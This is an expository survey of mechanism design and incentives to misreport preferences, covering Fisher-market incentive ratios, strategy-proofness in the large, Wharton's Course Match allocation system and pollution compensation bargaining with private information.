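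Watt gives an example of what can happen without continuity. There are n units for sale and n buyers. Of these buyers, n − 1 want one unit each and would pay up to 1 for it, while the last demands 2 − p units at price p. With honest reports, the price is 1 and everyone buys one unit. If the last buyer pretends to want only one unit and to value it at almost nothing, the price falls to almost zero. The last buyer still gets a unit because the others already have all they want. Its surplus rises from 0.5 to nearly 1.5, no matter how large n is.

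A party can also keep its influence by being the only one that wants a particular good. In the land and water example, suppose one party cares equally about both goods and everyone else cares almost exclusively about land. If the party is honest, it spends half its token on water that nobody else would have bought. If it claims almost no interest in water, it still gets nearly all the water and can spend almost the whole token on land. This misreport raises its true utility by 22 percent with two parties, 38 percent with ten and 41 percent with a thousand. Replication would remove this advantage, because copies of the party would compete for the water.

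Conditions on equilibrium prices are awkward to check in practice, so Watt uses a condition on the buyers' demand. Roughly, demand must change by at least some fixed amount for each unit change in price. When buyers value bundles in money and their types are independent random draws, it is enough for expected demand to have this property. The expected gain from the best lie then falls almost as fast as 1/n, which is faster than the rate of about 1/√n that strategy-proofness in the large guarantees for a much wider class of rules. The condition fails in the example of the collapsing price because the other buyers' demand doesn't change as the price varies below 1. If the buyers' values were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, with fewer units than buyers, a liar could move the price only as far as the next buyer's value, and the gaps between neighbouring values would shrink like 1/n.

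The combined waste also shrinks quickly when every trader lies at once. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) proved in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* that, in a market with m buyers and m sellers, this waste is of order 1/m² in any equilibrium.

### A worst case that rises towards two

These results concern typical markets or sequences of markets that satisfy some condition, whereas the incentive ratio measures the worst case. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on fixed supplies of goods. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Incentive ratio* that the ratio in such a market is at most 2 if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces a buyer's demand for another. When doubling a bundle also multiplies its utility by a fixed factor, they tighten the limit to 2 minus the misreporting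 buyer's share of the total budget, which is 2 − 1/n for n buyers with equal budgets.

Bei and colleagues found an example that reaches this limit. It has one unit of each of three goods, and the parties' utilities are linear. With ten parties, the first values the goods at 10, 9 and 0, and each of the other nine values them at 0, 1 and 9. If all are honest, the first party gets all of the first good, worth 10 to it, and the others share the rest. If the first party instead reports the same utilities as the others, except for a tiny value for the first good, it still gets that good because nobody else wants it. But according to its report that good is worth almost nothing, so the rule compensates it with nearly all of the second good, and its true utility rises to almost 19.

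The same construction gives factors of 1.5 with two parties, 1.9 with ten and 1.999 with a thousand. The worst-case factor therefore rises with the number of parties but never exceeds 2. The loss to each other party becomes harder to notice, falling from a tenth of its utility with ten parties to a thousandth with a thousand.

To prove that a lie can at most double a party's utility, suppose the lie wins it a bundle truly worth V. Set aside every part of the bundle whose share of the reported value is more than twice its share of the true value. These parts are truly worth less than V/2, since the reported shares add up to no more than 1. From the remainder, take parts truly worth V/2. If the only goods to divide were these parts and whatever the other parties received, an honest party would keep its parts. Its total utility would be V/2 instead of V, so each part would add twice the proportion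 to its utility, which is at least the proportion any other party would gain from that part. Restoring the goods left out cannot lower anyone's utility under the Nash rule, so honesty in the original problem yields at least V/2.

Aziz and colleagues also found the factor of 2 for the Nash rule with shared outcomes, and *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) lists it for Round-Robin, in which parties take turns picking whole items. For the utilities in the land and water example, Chen and colleagues found a smaller limit of e^(1/e), or about 1.445. A party can approach this limit in a large group if it is the only one interested in water and puts a weight of 1/e, about 0.37, on land. The limit is the same for the single good in the first example, as long as nobody may report an a above 1. The liar can get the water that nobody else wants while giving up almost no land, so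 the parties are in effect competing for land alone.

Chen and colleagues simulated markets with 10, 20 or 30 buyers and between 10 and 100 goods, drawing tastes and budgets at random. For each combination, they generated 100 markets and tried 1,000 random lies in each. The best of these lies raised the liar's utility by at most 15%, and sometimes they found no profitable lie. These figures understate what a well-informed liar could gain by computing its best lie instead of guessing.

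An earlier paper, *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016), explains more directly why the worst cases are unusual. It shows that a party's possible gain from lying shrinks as its largest share of any one good shrinks, and goes to zero in large markets where every share becomes small. The liar in the three-good example, by contrast, always holds all of the first good. The paper also shows that a coalition whose members coordinate their lies can multiply its utility by at most 1/(1 − s) if it holds at most a share s of any good. That limit is 1.11 for a tenth and 2 for a half. Adding parties therefore offers little protection if they organize into a few large blocs.

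Several changes to the problem remove the limit of 2. Chen and colleagues describe a buyer who badly needs a certain amount of one good and, beyond that, values the two goods equally. A rival can drive up the price of the needed good by pretending to want it. The buyer then has to spend nearly everything on that good, which leaves the other one cheap for the rival. If the rival has 1 percent of total income, its utility rises at least fiftyfold. The goods in this example are no longer substitutes, and the market outcome may differ from the outcome under the Nash rule.

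Letting the parties trade goods they already own has a similar effect. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) gives an example in which one party owns all the land and another all the water. The landowner wants both equally, while the water owner puts a weight of only 2 percent on land. With honest reports, water is so expensive that the landowner can buy just 2 percent of it. If the landowner instead claims no interest in water, the water becomes worthless and its owner can no longer buy anything. The landowner then ends up with all of both goods and ten times the utility it would get by reporting honestly. This factor grows without limit as the water owner's weight on land shrinks. Polak shows that for this family of utilities the ratio is bounded again if everyone owns a little of every good and each good is wanted by at least one party. The ratio is then at most the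 number of goods, and with two goods the limit is again e^(1/e).

Bei and colleagues also studied dividing land whose value varies from place to place, where a party can lie about where the valuable parts are. Under the Nash rule, the ratio is still 2. But if each party must receive a single connected plot, and nobody may prefer another's plot to their own, every rule's ratio grows in proportion to n.

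A designer can remove the incentive to misreport by discarding some of the goods. The Partial Allocation mechanism, which Bei and colleagues take from Richard Cole and co-authors, first computes the Nash division and then lets each party keep only a fraction of its bundle. This fraction is the product of the others' utilities divided by what that product would have been without the party, so a party keeps a smaller fraction the more its presence reduces the others' utilities. The mechanism is strategy-proof for goods with fixed boundaries. But if all parties have the same linear tastes, each keeps 50 percent of its bundle with two parties, 39 percent with ten and 37 percent with a thousand. Dividing everything equally would also be strategy-proof, and in this case it would waste nothing.

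One intermediate version raises the fraction to the power 0.5, so every party keeps at least 61 percent of its bundle and can gain at most a factor of 1.41 by lying.

### Lies that reproduce the market outcome

When all parties misreport their utilities, their misreports may offset one another. Sobel proved in 1981 that when two parties divide several goods under the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or some others, any equal-income market allocation for their true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they choose what to report. Kıbrıs generalized the result in 2002 to any number of parties who already own goods, and to every efficient bargaining rule that leaves nobody below their reported fallback.

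In equilibrium, the parties report utilities that are very different from their true ones. In the land and water example with two parties, one at 0.8 and one at 0.5, each starting with one unit of both goods, the market prices are 0.65 for land and 0.35 for water. In equilibrium, both parties claim to value x units of land and y units of water at their market price, 0.65x + 0.35y. Each therefore reports a fallback of 1, and since the reported value of all the goods is 2, there is no reported surplus to divide. The rule can choose only divisions that give each party a bundle with a market value of 1. To break the tie, the parties also propose a division. Both propose 1.23 units of land and 0.57 of water for the first party, which is what it would have received in a market with honest buyers.

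Neither party can improve on this. Whatever the first party reports, the second must receive goods worth at least 1 at market prices. The first party can therefore get a bundle worth at most 1, and it already has its favourite such bundle. The same reasoning holds for n parties, because the others' reports always limit a party to what it could have bought in the market.

Some equilibria have less attractive outcomes. Kıbrıs shows that if all parties report linear utilities, every equilibrium gives a market allocation, provided that each party prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one entirely. With two parties, this condition is unnecessary. The arbitrator could therefore avoid the less attractive outcomes by accepting only linear reports. Without that restriction, there are also equilibria with nonlinear reports, some of which appear in Sobel's earlier work,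 and nobody has characterized the full set. The parties must also know the market prices before they report. Unless they can observe prices in a similar market, they need to know a good deal about one another's tastes, which seems more plausible for two neighbours than for a thousand strangers.

A similar result holds for public goods, with a separate price for each party. In a Lindahl allocation, each party pays its own price per unit of the public good, the prices add up to the unit cost, and at these prices everyone wants the same amount. Suppose two parties each have 0.5 units of money, and each unit of money produces one unit of a public good. The first party would like to spend a fifth of its money on the public good and the second three fifths. The Lindahl prices are 0.25 and 0.75, so the parties pay 0.1 and 0.3, which produces 0.4 units. Kıbrıs shows that they reach this outcome in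 an equilibrium where the first claims to value each unit of the public good at 0.25 and the second at 0.75.

In this equilibrium, neither party faces the temptation that the farmers faced in the drainage example, because the claims add up to exactly the cost and there would be no public good if either party claimed less. With a thousand parties, the same equilibrium would require all of them to state values that add up to exactly the cost, and each to believe that the project depends on its own report. The result is also less robust than it is for private goods. In one of Kıbrıs's two-party examples, a single party whose tastes violate the condition on bundles is enough to produce an inefficient equilibrium, though the example uses a peculiar rule that switches abruptly from favouring one party to favouring the other.

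For private goods, researchers have also tried to bound the welfare lost in the worst equilibrium. *The Fisher Market Game* (Brânzei et al., 2014) proved that the game of misreporting to a Fisher market always has an equilibrium for three standard families of utilities. The possible loss in equilibrium depends on how welfare is measured. Bei and colleagues cite a later proof that lying at most halves the geometric mean of the parties' utilities, for any number of parties n. For the sum of utilities, Chen and colleagues report bounds of √n or n, which allow much larger losses in big groups. The sum can fall a lot if a few parties who value the goods very highly lose them to others who value them less.

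### A liar who knows the other side's utility

Stuart Armstrong's post *Lying in negotiations* makes a more pessimistic argument. Suppose two parties have agreed on a bargaining rule, and one is honest while the other is a liar who knows the honest party's utility function. Call an outcome admissible if the rule would choose it for some report by the liar. The liar can then get its favorite admissible outcome by submitting the report that leads to it. For the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, Armstrong counts as admissible every outcome that both parties prefer to disagreement.

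The argument is valid but almost true by definition, so its force depends on the size of the menu, which restrictions on reports can reduce considerably. To take nearly all of a single good, the liar must claim that it would rather have no deal than a smaller share, which means lying about its fallback. If the arbitrator has verified the fallbacks and the rule can use lotteries, the Nash rule guarantees an honest party at least half of its best possible utility. Gómez attributes this result to Sobel. In the one-good example with two parties, the honest party gets at least half a unit out of two. Banning claims to enjoy risk secures two thirds of a unit.

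With n parties, the general guarantee falls to 1/n of a party's best possible utility. That is no better than a lottery in which one party, drawn at random, takes everything. Armstrong discusses this kind of lottery as a bargaining rule because it leaves no reason to lie, since the winner picks its favourite outcome. But the parties give up most of the gains from agreement, and Armstrong suspects that all strategy-proof bargaining rules are variants of this lottery.

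A party that can get many different bundles by misreporting gains nothing from doing so if its truthful report already gets it the best one. Among the thousand parties dividing land and water, the party at 0.8 can get a wide range of bundles by varying its report. Nearly all of them cost one token at prices it can hardly influence, and the one it prefers among these is almost exactly the bundle it gets by reporting truthfully. If it knew every other party's utility function, it could compute its best report, 0.7998, and gain a hundred-thousandth of a percent.

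Armstrong suggests two remedies. Parties can conceal their utilities, or they can deal with many others at once, which makes it harder to construct a false utility function that exploits them all. Both should work against lies about tastes, because the best report then depends on what the others want, but neither prevents a party from exaggerating its tolerance of risk. Claiming a = 1 is best against any number of opponents, whatever their utilities.

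## Course allocation among 1,600 students at Wharton

Since autumn 2013, the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has run a market similar to the equal-income market that reproduces the Nash division of land and water. Its software, Course Match, allocates seats in up to 350 courses a semester among about 1,700 MBA students. Students report how much they value the courses. The software gives them budgets of artificial money, looks for a price for each course, and buys each student the best schedule he or she can afford. Wharton's training manual, which Azevedo and Budish quote, told students that thinking strategically would not help because each of them was only one of 1,600 and could not "influence the clearing price".

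Large numbers alone don't make this advice sound. Wharton previously used an auction for the same purpose, and there tactics did pay.

### From the auction to Course Match

In the auction, students received points and bid them on courses over several rounds. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how misreporting could help a student. Suppose a student has 1,000 points, values course A at 60 and course B at 40, and gets every course for which the bid reaches the price. Honest bids, proportional to these values, would be 600 for A and 400 for B. If A's price is 100 and B's is 500, the student gets only A with these bids but would have gotten both courses by bidding 200 for A and 800 for B.

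This lie doesn't change either price, so adding students doesn't reduce the gain from it. The student needs only a rough idea of the prices, which earlier auctions can provide. But as Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Course Match*, a student who guesses wrong could end up with no courses at all, despite having plenty of points.

The only course allocation rules that are both exactly strategy-proof and efficient are dictatorships, in which students pick whole schedules one after another. The first student gets an ideal schedule, and the last chooses from whatever is left.

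Course Match instead computes an approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), a method that the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011. The incomes can't be exactly equal because nobody can split a seat. If two students with one token each want the last seat in a course, both can afford it at any price up to 1 and neither can at a higher price. If one of them has 1.01 tokens, only that student can afford the seat at a price of 1.005. Wharton therefore adds a small random supplement to each budget. Second-year students have 5,000 units of artificial money plus a supplement of at most 80.

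Even with unequal budgets, there may be no prices at which demand matches the number of seats in every course. Budish proved that the mismatch need not be large. If zⱼ is the number of seats by which course j misses its target, some set of prices keeps

√(z₁² + … + z_M²) ≤ √(kM/2),

where M is the number of courses and k is the most that any student can take. With 300 courses and k = 8, this allows an error of two seats in every course. The limit doesn't depend on the number of students, so the error becomes a smaller share of all seats as the school and its courses grow.

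The approximate prices that Course Match finds can leave some courses over capacity, so it raises prices until none is. It then lets each student in turn use a budget up to 10 percent larger to buy seats left empty. This last step changed the schedules of 222 of 1,650 students in the first semester and 147 of 1,700 in the second.

If a student with a budget of 1,000 honestly reports values of 60 and 40 for two courses priced at 100 and 500, Course Match gives the student both. The software chooses the schedule after finding the prices, so the student doesn't need to guess them.

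### Strategy-proofness in the large

Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) captures this difference between the two systems. Call a complete description of a party's preferences its type. There are finitely many types, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be a probability distribution over types, and let φₙ(s, μ) be the lottery over outcomes that a party faces if it reports type s while the other n − 1 reports are independent draws from μ. A rule is SP-L if, for every μ that gives each type a positive probability and every ε > 0, there is a number n₀ such that

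u_t(φₙ(t, μ)) ≥ u_t(φₙ(s, μ)) − ε

for all n ≥ n₀ and all types t and s. In other words, once the group is large enough, a party can't expect to gain more than ε by reporting a type other than its own.

SP-L relaxes strategy-proofness in two ways. It allows a small gain from misreporting if that gain disappears as n grows, and it averages the gain over lists of reports drawn from μ instead of considering every possible list separately. Nearly all the rules that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L would fail if the gain had to vanish for every list.

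SP-L is stricter than approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be nearly optimal only under the one distribution that all the parties are assumed to know is correct. Under an SP-L rule, a student in a large school can be wrong about which courses are popular and still do nearly as well as possible by being honest. The same is true of a student who can't decide between several forecasts, because honesty is nearly optimal under each one.

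Full support, the requirement that every type has a positive probability, excludes some far-fetched manipulations. One is the trick, mentioned earlier, of lowering an auction's market-clearing price by asking for slightly less. If there are two units per bidder and each of the others wants exactly two at up to $100 apiece, asking for one unit instead of two cuts the price from $100 to zero. Uncertainty about the others' types doesn't always prevent this, since the trick still works if their limits are equally likely to be $100 or $200. But the bidder has to know that nobody would take an extra unit at, say, $50, and few people could know that about thousands of strangers. With full support, demand changes at every possible price, and one bidder's request is very unlikely to move the price much.

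The random draws also explain why SP-L generalizes price-taking, the assumption that traders treat prices as given. Prices in a course market depend on the overall distribution of reports. When the other reports are random and the group is large, one more report hardly changes how likely each distribution is. Each student therefore faces something close to a fixed menu, with a schedule for each possible report. A rule is SP-L if, in the limit, every type gets its favourite item on the menu by reporting truthfully. In the points auction, the student who valued the courses at 60 and 40 could get their favourite item only by bidding as if the values were 20 and 80.

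The same test applies to rules without prices. Under the probabilistic serial rule, everyone claims shares of their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and each share is a probability of receiving that object. The times when objects run out serve the same role as prices because they determine what a person gets for a given report.

### Why a rule without envy leaves little to gain

A rule is envy-free if, according to the reported preferences, no party prefers another party's outcome to its own. A rule is anonymous if a party's outcome depends only on its own report and on how many parties submit each possible report. Azevedo and Budish prove that every rule with both properties is SP-L.

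The proof, which Azevedo and Budish (2018) give in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, splits the gain from a lie into two parts. Let F be the list of shares that each type makes up among all n reports. Let Φ(s, F) be the outcome for a party that reports s, and let P(F | s) be the probability of F when that party reports s. If a party of type t reports s, its expected gain is the sum of

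- envy: Σ P(F | t) · [u_t(Φ(s, F)) − u_t(Φ(t, F))]
- influence: Σ [P(F | s) − P(F | t)] · u_t(Φ(s, F)),

where both sums run over all possible F.

The envy term compares the party's own outcome with that of someone who reported s, while the overall distribution stays fixed. Under an envy-free rule, this term can't be positive if someone reported s. With full support, the probability that no one reported s shrinks exponentially as n grows.

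The influence term measures how far a single report shifts the odds of each F. Reporting s instead of t multiplies the probability of F by

[F(s)/μ(s)] / [F(t)/μ(t)],

where F(s) is the share of parties reporting s. In a large group, each share is usually within about 1/√n of its expected value, so this factor is within about 1/√n of 1. Since no utility exceeds 1, the influence term also shrinks at roughly that rate. With two equally likely types, it can't exceed the probability of the most likely number of heads in n − 1 coin tosses. This is 0.5 with two parties, 0.25 with ten and 0.025 with a thousand.

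No rule can guarantee an envy-free allocation of course seats, because when two students with identical preferences both want the last seat, whoever misses out may envy the other. Azevedo and Budish therefore prove a second version of their result for rules that break ties by lottery. It requires only that, after the lottery, nobody envies a party with a worse number. A-CEEI meets this condition because a student with a larger budget can afford any schedule that a student with a smaller budget buys.

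A student can still envy somebody who had better luck, so the proof has to show that this envy is small on average. It divides the lottery numbers into K equal bands and compares students of types t and s. A type-t student never envies a type-s student in the next band down. If both types are spread evenly across the bands, pairing each band of type-s students with the type-t students one band higher leaves only the top band of type-s students unpaired. Average envy is therefore of order 1/K, and this average is also what an individual type-t student can expect before the lottery. In a larger group, the lottery spreads both types more evenly, so K can be larger. The guaranteed limit on the gain from lying then falls slowly, at a rate of about 1/n^¼. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many students, compared with four times as many under an envy-free rule.

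Wharton gives second-year students much larger budgets than first-years, so its rule isn't fully anonymous. The theorem extends to such cases if the comparisons are made within each group. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) uses the extension to prove that a market in which some students have priority for certain courses is SP-L.

It is less clear whether the theorem covers all of Course Match, because the last step hands out extra money in a fixed order. Budish and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in a large school, where the remaining errors affect a vanishing share of seats. But Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) write in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that the step is not known to be SP-L. Two of them also helped develop Course Match.

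### Which rules fail, and what people do under them

Azevedo and Budish classify well-known rules that are not strategy-proof by whether participants can still gain by lying when the group is large. The table shows the main contrasts.

| Problem | Lying can pay in any size of group | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Selling identical units | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one object each, such as a school place | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial |
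| Assigning course schedules | Bidding-points auction, Harvard draft | A-CEEI |
| Matching two sides, such as doctors and hospitals | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |

In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid, so a bidder who values a unit at $100 and expects any bid above $60 to win does better by bidding $61 than $100, however many others take part. In a uniform-price auction, lowering a bid saves money only if it changes the price that all winners pay. Consistent with this, researchers studying government bond sales have found that bidders bid well below their values in pay-as-bid auctions but only negligibly below them in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders.

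Under the Boston mechanism, schools first admit pupils who ranked them first, and only then consider those who ranked them second. A family that lists an unattainable school first may find its second choice already full. Studies found that some parents strategically ranked a less popular school high, while others wasted their top choices on schools they had no chance of getting. In extreme cases, a child got none of the schools on the family's list.

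Deferred acceptance avoids this penalty because each school accepts applicants only provisionally, so an applicant rejected by one school can still displace a weaker applicant at the next. An ambitious first choice therefore doesn't reduce the chance of getting into the second. The side that receives applications can sometimes gain by misreporting its own preferences, but there is less opportunity to do so in a large market.

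At Harvard Business School, students took turns receiving one course at a time, based on rankings they had submitted. Suppose a student's favourite course rarely fills up, but their second favourite is full after the first round. The student can get both by ranking the second favourite first, whereas an honest ranking would get them the favourite but not the second. To misreport in this way, a student needs to know only which courses tend to fill up.

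For a 2012 study, Budish and Estelle Cantillon had data on both the rankings that Harvard students submitted and the students' true preferences. According to Azevedo and Budish, the study showed that students misreported strategically and that this left them worse off as a group than honest reports would have. Students would also have done better as a group if they had all lied optimally, and some individuals clearly chose poor strategies. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) describes the resulting welfare losses as large.

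People sometimes misreport even under strategy-proof rules. Surveys have found that some American medical graduates do so when applying for hospital training posts, partly because some misunderstand the procedure. False reports therefore don't prove that a rule rewards them. But laboratory studies find significantly fewer false reports under strategy-proof rules than under easily manipulable ones, so incentives seem to affect what people submit.

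### What a designer gives up by requiring SP-L

Azevedo and Budish prove that, in large groups, insisting on near-honesty rules out almost none of the good outcomes that parties could reach by behaving strategically. Suppose that types are independent draws from a distribution μ that everyone knows, and that for every full-support μ some procedure has an exact or approximate equilibrium that leads to the outcomes the designer wants. If these outcomes change continuously with the parties' beliefs about μ, some SP-L rule produces approximately the same outcomes, and the approximation becomes exact as n grows.

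As with the revelation principle, the proof constructs a rule that chooses strategies for the parties, but this rule estimates μ from the reported types and uses the equilibrium strategies for that estimate. With the Boston mechanism, for instance, families would report their real preferences and the software would compute which school each should rank first. A family that lied would get a strategy suited to a different family, and its false report would hardly change the estimate of μ.

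The standard construction requires the designer to know the distribution μ in advance. If others misreport, the strategies it chooses may be wrong for the actual reports. Azevedo and Budish's version adapts to the distribution of the actual reports, so honesty stays nearly optimal even when others lie. The theorem doesn't cover outcomes that change abruptly when beliefs change slightly, and in these cases requiring SP-L can make the results much worse.

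### How Course Match has performed

Wharton surveyed its students before and after Course Match replaced the auction. Between the auction's last year and Course Match's first, the share who gave one of the top two scores for satisfaction with their schedule rose from 45 to 64 percent. The share who gave one of the top two scores for the system's fairness rose from 28 to 65 percent. In the autumn semester, the share of second-years without a seat in any of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32 to 13 percent.

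The surveys offer only indirect evidence that satisfied students described their preferences accurately. In theory, students rank every possible schedule, but this is impossible with hundreds of courses. In Course Match, they instead score each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 for any pair of courses they want, or don't want, to take together. They can then inspect the ranking of schedules that these numbers imply and correct it. They can't enter preferences about combinations of three or more courses.

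Honest students can also make mistakes. Budish and colleagues, citing a later study by Budish and Judd Kessler, acknowledge that students do not report their full preferences perfectly. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) criticizes Course Match for demanding too much of students, and notes that it can't guarantee good schedules to those who fail to express what they want. SP-L doesn't prevent these mistakes, because it only removes the reason to lie.

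The 2017 paper on Course Match sometimes calls the system strategy-proof, which is a stronger claim than SP-L and one the theorem doesn't support. At realistic sizes, the theorem doesn't even guarantee that the gain from lying is small, because that would require many more students than types. If students score just 50 courses from 0 to 100, there are already more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible reports.

To test whether students can gain by lying in practice, the 2023 team ran a computer search on data from three business schools, each with about 50 courses. The team treated the submitted scores as true, raised or lowered a student's score for one course at a time, and kept any change that increased the student's expected utility. They then tested each promising lie in at least 100 further runs. The original algorithm was too slow, so they used a faster successor that fills courses exactly by making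 small changes to students' budgets after seeing their reports.

These changes could reward lying, so the team compared three versions. The basic version has no safeguard. The second forbids any allocation in which a student envies somebody with a worse lottery number. The third uses a stricter definition of envy. For comparison, the team also applied the rules of the Harvard draft to the same data. The table shows how many students could gain by lying if they knew everyone else's report but not the lottery numbers. The average gain for those students is in brackets.

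| School | Basic version | Envy safeguard | Stricter safeguard | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Ivy League, about 500 | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Another school, about 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

The number of students doesn't explain the pattern, since two schools of about the same size had very different results. The team isn't sure why, but observed that two courses at the Ivy League school were so popular that their prices exceeded some students' budgets.

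Both safeguarded versions are SP-L in theory, but with the weaker safeguard, 15 students at the Ivy League school could still gain substantially by lying. The team simplified one of these lies into an example in which Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular course. Alice likes independent study even more, and it is free and unlimited. Bob's second choice is a cheap course that is already full. If Bob doesn't get into the popular course, he will overfill the cheap one, so the algorithm lowers Alice's budget and gives Bob the seat.

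The safeguard doesn't help an honest Alice, because she prefers her independent study to Bob's seat and so doesn't envy him. If she claims to prefer the seat, she counts as envying him, and whenever she has the better lottery number, the algorithm can no longer push her budget below his. She risks nothing by lying, since she gets independent study anyway. The stricter safeguard compares Alice's schedule with the best one she could build from Bob's courses and any free ones. By that standard an honest Alice already envies Bob, so she has no need to lie.

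At the Ivy League school, the average gain for students who misreported was smaller when they knew only the general mix of preferences and not the actual reports. It fell from 13.5 to 7.4 percent in the basic version and from 8.5 to 4.7 percent with the weaker safeguard. Under the Harvard draft, misreporting remained worthwhile for 63, 117 and 64 students at the three schools, with average gains of 9 to 22 percent. SP-L is meant to capture this contrast, since a student can exploit the draft knowing only roughly which courses are popular.

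The search could have missed more complicated lies, and it used more information than a real student would have. Budish and colleagues suspect that some lies also benefit students under the original version of A-CEEI, which they couldn't test. Two of them are founding directors of Cognomos, which sells the software. Still, the search found many beneficial lies under the draft and almost none with the stricter safeguard, which is meaningful evidence that simple lies rarely help students when that safeguard is used.

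All these results concern a student's own schedule. Azevedo and Budish's framework gives each party a separate outcome and assumes that the party cares only about that outcome. But a school can also use the reports for decisions that affect everybody. Budish and colleagues suggest that Wharton could use them to decide which courses to offer, because they show how many students would take each course if seats were unlimited. Students who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate their interest in a course they wanted the school to keep, even if everyone got the best schedule they could afford. A test for envy can't detect this problem, because all students choose from the same list of courses and so nobody has a better list to envy.

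## Pollution settlements in which every resident can refuse

Smoke from a factory reaches everyone in a town, whatever they say about it. Suppose a factory would earn rn by operating in a town of n residents, or r per resident. Its pollution would cause each resident a loss that nobody else can observe. Every resident has a right to clean air, so the factory needs everyone's consent and can offer compensation to get it.

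If the losses were public and totaled less than rn, the plant could pay each resident slightly more than their loss and keep the rest. This is the reasoning behind the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) and *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proved that this reasoning fails when losses are private. If the losses are also statistically independent, the chance of an efficient agreement goes to zero as the number of residents grows.

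A resident's loss is the least the resident will accept, so it plays the same role as a fallback in the division of a sum. Suppose each resident loses either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and r = 0.75. An equal split removes the incentive to lie, but it offers everyone 0.75, and a resident who would lose 1 refuses. Everyone accepts only if nobody would lose 1, which happens 25 percent of the time with two residents and 0.1 percent with ten.

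### What a false claim earns

Suppose first that an arbitrator believes whatever losses the residents claim. The arbitrator lets the plant operate if the claimed losses add up to no more than its revenue, and makes it pay each resident the claimed amount. A resident with no loss gets nothing by being honest, but gets 1 by claiming a loss of 1 if the plant still operates.

If the others are honest, the plant still opens with probability 50 percent when n is 2, 91 percent when n is 10 and almost 100 percent when n is 100. The expected gain from the lie rises from 0.5 to 0.91 to nearly 1, because the lie becomes less likely to stop the plant from opening while the payment stays the same. If all the residents with no loss lie for this reason, the plant never opens, because the claims add up to n and it can pay only 0.75n.

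### Why the compensation runs out

To keep residents honest, the arbitrator must pay those with no loss as much as they could get by lying. Let H be the probability that the plant operates if a given resident claims a loss of 1, and L the probability if that resident claims 0.

1. A resident who really would lose 1 expects to lose H, and will refuse unless the expected compensation is at least H.
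2. A resident with no loss could submit the same claim. Because losses are independent, both kinds of resident have the same beliefs about their neighbours and expect the same compensation from this claim. An honest resident with no loss must therefore also expect at least H.
3. Average compensation is then at least H per resident, while the plant's expected revenue per resident is 0.75 × (H + L)/2. The revenue covers the compensation only if H is at most 0.6L.

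One resident's high claim must therefore cut the chance of operation by at least 40 percent. This is easy to arrange with two residents, but with a hundred, one claim seldom has that much influence unless the arbitrator lets the plant operate only in very unusual circumstances.

Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, derives a general version of this condition and the scheme that lets the plant operate as often as possible. This scheme lets the plant operate if the number of high claims is below a cutoff, and uses a lottery to decide if the number equals the cutoff. With independent losses and r = 0.75, the condition requires that the share of residents with high losses average no more than 37.5 percent over the cases in which the plant operates. The expected share over all cases is 50 percent.

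With ten residents, operating the plant is efficient if at most seven have high losses, which is true of 968 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations. The best scheme lets the plant operate when at most four residents claim high losses, and with probability 59/126 when five do, which is equivalent to operating in 504 of the 1,024 combinations. With a hundred residents, the best scheme lets the plant operate when at most 38 claim high losses, and about 71 percent of the time when 39 do.

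| Residents | Chance that operating is efficient | Compensation needed per resident to operate whenever efficient | Revenue per resident if so | Highest achievable chance of operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 49.2% |
| 100 | over 99.99999% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.55% |

With two residents, the plant has money to spare, so it could even buy permission to operate sometimes when both have high losses. With a thousand residents, its highest achievable chance of operating is less than one in a hundred trillion.

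If the plant is more profitable, the failure still occurs, but with a larger number of residents. At r = 0.9, the best scheme lets the plant operate 38 percent of the time with a hundred residents and about 0.2 percent of the time with a thousand. The problem disappears only at r = 1, because the plant can then pay every resident the highest possible loss without asking them to report their actual losses.

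These limits are generous to the arbitrator. The budget has to balance only on average, so the arbitrator can borrow in bad cases and repay in good ones. Residents also decide whether to take part before they hear one another's claims. Agreement would be harder to reach if they could still withdraw afterwards.

### How far the result extends

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem applies, under very mild conditions, to any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. They also give an example in which the probability of agreement goes to zero as the number of parties grows, even though everybody knows that agreement would be efficient.

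Roberts (1976), in *The incentives for correct revelation of preferences and the number of consumers*, had reached a similar conclusion about public goods. As Dearden (1997) explains in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, Roberts considered only strategy-proof schemes whose budget balances exactly. The later papers found that the problem persists in large groups even when honesty only has to be best on average, against honest neighbours, and the budget only has to balance on average.

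Residents overstate their losses because they hold the right to clean air. If the plant instead has the right to pollute, the residents must raise money to pay it to stop. As Neeman (1999) explains in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, they then gain by understating their losses, like the farmers who shared the cost of a drainage system.

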